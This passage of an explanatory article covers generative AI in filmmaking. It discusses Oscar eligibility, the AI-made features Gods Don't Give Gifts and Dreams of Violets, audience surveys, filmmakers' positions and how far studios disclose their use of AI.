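| A generated sea and lighthouse behind the sisters | Written approval | The sisters can compete for acting awards, and voters judge the human share of the images |
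| A calmer look on the younger sister's face | Written approval, and possibly her consent | She is probably still eligible, but the Academy may ask what she did herself |
| A synthetic lighthouse keeper | Written approval | The keeper can't compete for an acting award |

In January 2025, the editor of *The Brutalist* told RedShark that AI had adjusted some of the Hungarian dialogue spoken by Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones, which raised the question of whether a performance altered by AI should be eligible for awards. Brody won the Oscar for best actor two months later. He would probably be eligible under the 2026 rule too, because he performed the role and AI altered only some sounds, but the published rule doesn't limit how much AI may alter a performance.

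### A film in search of a category

*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film by Zack London, has tested the rules more directly. It opened on 4 December for a week in one Los Angeles cinema to qualify for awards, and its wide release is due on 22 January 2027. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) reported that generative AI made every image and called the opening the first major cinema release of a fully AI feature. That description is generous, since the opening was limited to one cinema and a Chinese film with AI-generated images had already opened nationwide in October.

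In November the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences ruled the film ineligible for the animation prize. Its *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026) lists 38 films, including *Toy Story 5*, but not London's. *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* (El Khyat, 2026) reports that the Academy's definition of animation requires people to create the movement and bring the characters to life. The producer, Edward Saatchi, planned to appeal. His team also entered the film for directing, adapted screenplay and visual effects, so its images might still win the effects prize.

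London's case is that about 31 people worked 60-hour weeks for a year, and that human actors provided all the voices. He described the images as "a new form of CGI", according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). The crew's hours and the actors' voices are good reasons to call the film human work, but weaker reasons to call it animation, because that depends on who made the characters move, and live-action films also have hard-working crews and human voices.

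Saatchi called the film animation partly for commercial reasons. He told *The Hollywood Reporter* that the team was presenting it to cinemas that way because it felt more natural to them, and that the first task was to make cinema owners comfortable. London said he didn't want to hide the AI, but that mentioning it "sucks all the air out of the room". The film's publicity shows that a company can be open about AI and still choose the least alarming name for it. Early reviews were mixed, according to *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026).

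Festivals are also divided over generative AI films. The Manchester Animation Festival has banned them from its 2027 edition, according to Indie Shorts Mag's *Manchester Animation Festival Bans Generative AI Films for 2027* (2026), but the Tribeca Festival in New York premiered one in June 2026.

### Dreams of Violets

The Tribeca film was *Dreams of Violets*, a 74-minute drama about the killing of protesters in Iran in January 2026. Fountain 0's *“Dreams of Violets” to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* (2026), the producer's press release, billed it as the first fully AI-generated feature-length "live-action" film accepted by a major festival. Nobody filmed any live action, so the label presumably refers to the realistic style. Saatchi called images of this kind "animation".

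Fountain 0 reported that Ash and Pooya Koosha had made the film in two months for less than $2,000. That is less than $28 per minute of film. The sum can't include ordinary wages for two months of work, so it reflects the cost of the software more than what a studio would have to spend.

Reviewers disliked most of *Dreams of Violets*. TheWrap's critic found the movement stiff, the faces generic and the dialogue muddy. Much of the dialogue was made by altering Koosha's voice. The critic still thought AI might help film-makers who can't safely show what a government has done. Owen Gleiberman of *Variety* judged it "mostly a bust" as a film but better as an AI showreel, according to Rotten Tomatoes' *Dreams of Violets* (2026).

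The fiercest objection was moral. The A.V. Club's *We watched Tribeca's AI snuff film so you don't have to* noted moving walls and repeated scenes, but mainly accused Koosha of turning real deaths into a spectacle of people who never existed. It also asked why he hadn't made a documentary from witnesses' footage. Censorship partly explains why, because a drama can show what nobody managed to film. But a drama also gives viewers invented images of real killings, and a clip could circulate without an explanation that the images were invented. Better software would fix the moving walls, but it would also make those images more convincing. Netflix's guidance warns partners against fabricated scenes that viewers might mistake for real events.

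### What people say and what they watch

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, and 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people. But 53% had little or no confidence that they could tell.

Pew's question covered everything from news pictures to advertisements, and did not separate a generated sky from a generated actor or script. The difference is likely to matter, since 74% of respondents in the same survey were willing to give AI at least a small role in forecasting the weather, while 73% wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith. Film audiences might likewise accept AI for removing a stunt wire but not for creating a lead actor, though the Pew results can't show where they would draw the line.

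In 2025, RedShark called public opinion on generative AI "strongly negative", citing anger over *The Brutalist*. The headline of TechRadar's *'There is nothing like human'*, from October 2026, said audiences were turning against AI films. Online anger is poor evidence of what most people think, since people who don't mind AI rarely post about it.

Ticket sales don't settle how audiences feel about AI either. *The Brutalist* took about $50 million worldwide and won three Oscars despite the controversy over its use of AI, but AI had changed only a few spoken sounds. The gross of *Young Washington* is also weak evidence, because AI helped with only a small share of the shots and many ticket buyers may not have known. RedShark noted that Netflix renewed *El Eternauta* despite the controversy, but Netflix had ordered the second season before Sarandos mentioned the AI, so the renewal can't show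 how viewers reacted.

The Chinese feature is the clearest commercial disappointment. It had 10,000 screenings on its opening day but struggled to sell tickets, according to gen-ai.news' *China’s First Fully AI-Generated Film is Crashing and Burning* (2026). Viewers may have objected to the use of AI or just disliked how the film looked. All four cases are consistent with audiences tolerating small amounts of AI and rejecting films made entirely with it, but four titles that differ in story, budget and country are far too few to prove this.

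Netflix could learn more than this by showing an AI label on a title's page to half of its subscribers and comparing how many people in each group started the title and how many finished it.

### Film-makers for and against

Guillermo del Toro is the best-known filmmaker to reject generative AI. Asked about it in a radio interview in October 2025, while promoting *Frankenstein*, he said, "I'd rather die." He compared the arrogance of some technology executives to Victor Frankenstein's, saying they create something without considering the consequences. His objection doesn't depend on the quality of the tools.

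James Cameron joined the board of the AI company Stability AI in 2024 and has argued that effects artists need to work about twice as fast for studios to keep making films like his. But in late 2025 he called the idea of generating an actor and a performance from a prompt "horrifying". Affleck's limit is judgement, which he says takes decades to build and "only people can have". That allows many uses of AI, as long as someone with experience chooses the result.

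TechRadar reported that DreamWorks co-founder Jeffrey Katzenberg was launching a studio focused on AI, though he had considered AI's output "slop" until a couple of months earlier. He expects lower costs to lead to more films.

In April 2025 Natasha Lyonne announced *Uncanny Valley*, her first feature as a director, about a teenage girl absorbed in a video game. She wrote it with Brit Marling and planned to combine live action with AI-made images from Marey, the model that Moonvalley trained on owned and licensed footage. Critics online still attacked her for helping to make AI normal in film-making, and many dismissed the idea of an "ethical" model. She angered more people by recalling, in Shapiro's *New York* feature, that David Lynch, who had died in January 2025, had compared AI to a pencil.

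Lyonne complained that people had reacted to headlines without reading further. She had a point, since a film with real actors and some generated images is much closer to *House of David* than to *Dreams of Violets*. But training a model on licensed footage addresses only the complaint about copying. It wouldn't satisfy del Toro, and it doesn't help an effects artist who loses work to the model.

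### What studios choose to reveal

Studios talk about AI more than they did in 2023, but mostly about uses that few viewers would mind. Netflix has publicised its use of AI to create crowds, historical battles and a collapsing building. Erwin readily discusses his AI-generated seas and stresses that Kingsley's performance is real. Affleck would not say which scenes in *Animals* used AI. The public learned about the AI-altered voices in *The Brutalist* from an editor's interview with a technical magazine, not from the film's publicity.

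There are exceptions. Netflix disclosed the AI de-ageing in *Happy Gilmore 2*, although it changed actors' faces. Lionsgate Play has advertised its AI-made leading man, and Fountain 0 built its whole campaign around AI. Novelty is part of what those two companies are selling, whereas a studio with a famous cast has more to lose if viewers start to doubt the performances.

Outsiders can't calculate what share of their AI use studios disclose, because they can't count undisclosed uses. Netflix could calculate its own share, since its partners have had to report their plans to use AI since 2025. It could also add an AI credit like the one on *Dog and Boy* to all 300 titles, including any in which AI changed an actor's face.
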